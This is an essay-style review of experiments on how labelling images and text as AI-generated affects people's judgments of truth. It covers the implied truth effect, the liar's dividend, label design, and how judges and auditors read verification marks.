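In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) varied whether a claim was true separately from whether its image was AI-generated. They asked 1,354 people in the US and the EU to judge whether the claims in 24 news posts were true. There were six posts for each combination of true or false claim and AI or human-made image. One group saw no labels, another saw a correct label on every AI image, and a third saw labels that were wrong for a third of the posts.

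Half the claims with AI images were true, so a correct label gave no clue to whether a claim was true. Participants used it as a clue anyway:

| Post | Correct judgments in the groups with labels, compared with no labels |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | More |
| True claim, AI image | Fewer |
| False claim, human-made image | Fewer |
| True claim, human-made image | No significant difference |

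The benefit in the first row was small. Participants correctly rejected false claims with AI images 84.9 per cent of the time when the image had a label and 82.1 per cent when it did not.

To measure overall judgment, the researchers used a standard score from psychology,

$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $H$ is the share of true claims a person accepts, $F$ is the share of false claims they accept, and $z$ converts each share into standard deviations on a bell curve. Someone who cannot tell true from false scores 0. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. Given how sceptical participants were on average, a score of 0.47 corresponds to accepting about 41 per cent of true claims and 24 per cent of false ones. At 0.41, the figures are about 40 and 25 per cent.

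The labels therefore did very little harm overall, and the difference was barely statistically significant. But they did not improve judgment either. They mostly changed which posts people got wrong, and made people more likely to believe false captions on real photographs.

Participants relied on the labels even though many distrusted them. In the group that saw only correct labels, 67 per cent thought they had noticed unlabelled AI images. Asking people whether they trust a mark is therefore a poor way to measure how much it influences them.

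*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* supports part of this result with two survey experiments on 11,044 people. According to its abstract, labels on AI images reduced people's belief in political posts and their willingness to share them, even when the claims were true.

Research on written text is more mixed. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested a representative sample of British adults. The half who saw an article with an AI label rated it as less accurate than the other half did. Their lower rating may be reasonable, because AI models sometimes invent facts, so a text's origin can be some evidence about its accuracy. It is much harder to defend the effect in an experiment with more than 400 people, described by The Debrief, where AI disclosure made correct science posts less credible and false ones more credible.

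A label may also change what people think of a message without changing its effect on them. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 1,601 Americans and give the result in their title, *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less, whether or not disclosure was compulsory.

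### The implied truth effect

In 2020 Gordon Pennycook and colleagues described the implied truth effect. When a platform puts warnings on some false stories, people are more likely to believe the stories without warnings, because they assume those stories have passed a check.

This reasoning is sound up to a point. Suppose 200 of 1,000 stories are false and fact-checkers put warnings on 60 of them. Of the 940 stories without warnings, 140 are false, or about 15 per cent instead of 20. A reader should therefore trust an unmarked story slightly more than before, but it would be a mistake to trust it much more or to assume that someone has checked it.

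Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, looked for the same effect with AI labels. In April 2025 they showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, half with AI images and half with real news photographs. One group saw no labels. In the other two, three of the six AI images were labelled, as "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other. Both labels reduced the perceived authenticity of the images that carried them by about 0.27 standard deviations, while that of unlabelled images rose by roughly 0.05.

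These figures suggest how many AI images a platform would need to label. If it labels a share $\ell$ of them, the average change in belief in AI images is

$$-0.27\,\ell + 0.054\,(1-\ell),$$

which is negative only when $\ell$ is more than one in six. A platform that labelled fewer could make people more likely to believe AI images on average. The true threshold is probably lower, because the effect on unlabelled images should shrink as labels become rarer.

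Greater belief in the unlabelled images was also partly justified, because only three of those nine images were AI-generated, compared with six of all twelve. Belief increased for the real photographs as well as for the unlabelled AI images.

The results from Höltervennhoff and colleagues are clearer evidence of a mistake. In their correctly labelled group, a missing label reliably meant that a person had made the image, but half of those images accompanied false claims. Participants who became more willing to believe such claims had treated evidence about who made the image as evidence that the claim was true.

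Altay and Gilardi tested AI labels on news headlines and found no spillover to unlabelled headlines. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that the effect may differ between text and images. Experiments that varied labels on images found a small spillover, but a platform that labelled most AI content would probably still reduce belief in that content.

Pawelczyk and colleagues do not fully separate an image's origin from its truth. They measured "authenticity" by asking whether the event in the picture had happened. One AI image, for example, showed the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring after a real fight. A participant who answered "no" might have recognised the image as AI-generated or known that Tyson never held the flag. The researchers could have distinguished these explanations by including an AI illustration of a real event or an old photograph with a new caption.

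### The liar's dividend

The liar's dividend is what someone gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) warns that teaching people about deepfakes may increase it, because people who know how good fakes have become can start to doubt genuine recordings.

In five survey experiments published in 2024, Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians benefit from dismissing true stories as fake. More than 15,000 American adults learned about real political scandals and then read a politician's claim that the story was fake. The claim increased support for the politician when the evidence was a written report, but had little effect when the evidence was a video. The experiments did not test verification marks, so they do not show whether a signature would have made the false claim less effective.

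A Sudanese case also suggests that a denial can fail without any technical check. In July 2023 the politician Mubarak Ardol dismissed a recording of himself as AI-generated, although investigations established that it was authentic. According to *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), most commenters on his post rejected his claim. They thought AI could not imitate the inside jokes and local slang, and many pointed to his reputation. These commenters are not a representative sample, and slang will become weaker evidence of authenticity as AI improves.

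To test whether verification helps, researchers could show people a genuine recording with or without a valid manifest, followed by a denial. The results on provenance give some reason to expect a valid manifest would make the denial less convincing. They also suggest that if an "invalid" mark can lower a true picture's rating by more than a point on a five-point scale, a liar would benefit greatly from a damaged manifest.

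### Whether better labels help

Changing a label's design or name has had little effect so far. Feng and colleagues tried three designs and four names, including "Content Credentials" and "Content History", and found no significant differences in trust, accuracy or understanding. Participants rated their own understanding at 4.11 out of 5, but one wanted to replace "incomplete credentials" with "unreliable source", and another asked for green to mean trustworthy and red untrustworthy. Such colours would be easy to read but would make people more likely to confuse credentials with trustworthiness, so the researchers suggest that early versions might avoid colour.

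*Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) found that people saw more detailed AI labels as more transparent but did not engage with the images differently. Users may like labels that seem transparent, but that doesn't show that they understand them.

A platform could instead warn directly that a post may be misleading. *Unspectacular Feed* reports that both origin labels and such warnings have reduced belief in misleading posts, and that the warnings are better at discouraging people from sharing them. But somebody has to judge whether a post is misleading, because a signature or watermark can't establish that.

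Höltervennhoff and colleagues sensibly want platforms to explain that an AI label does not mean a claim is false, but they did not test whether an explanation would prevent the errors they found. The padlock is a discouraging precedent because people misread it even though many organisations, including the FBI, had published guidance that it did not mean a website was safe. The display research that Young and colleagues have called for could at least reveal such misreadings before millions of people learn them.

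### Judges, regulators and auditors

Most of these participants were members of the public who spent about ten minutes on a survey, and those in Google's study earned 85 cents. Participants had nothing to lose by being wrong, but the questions drew their attention to trust, so they may have noticed marks they would otherwise have ignored. Similarly, most voters ignored their printed ballots until someone prompted them.

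A judge has far more time, hears from an opposing lawyer and usually has to give reasons, which should help the judge distinguish a valid signature from a true claim. The court in *Fabian v. Renovate America* made this distinction when it refused to accept the words "ID Verification Complete" without an explanation. But legal training doesn't guarantee that a judge will do so. The majority in *Aerotek v. Boyd* inferred who had clicked from credentials that may not have been secret.

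Experiments closer to professional work have tested a different skill, telling real images from synthetic ones by eye. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), 136 adults without specialist training judged whether photographs of the kind used as legal evidence were real or synthetic. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026) tested analysts before and after a course. They improved, but every analyst took the course, so practice might explain some of the improvement. Neither experiment included verification marks, and someone who is good at spotting fakes could still misunderstand what a valid manifest establishes.

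Jia and colleagues propose a test better suited to professionals. Researchers would follow a file from its creation to a disputed decision, give each reviewer only the evidence they would normally receive, and measure the quality of the decision. AI audits could be tested the same way. For example, researchers could give auditors a valid proof that a lender's model is fair on 1,000 applications, then count how many auditors ask to see another 1,000 that the proof doesn't cover.
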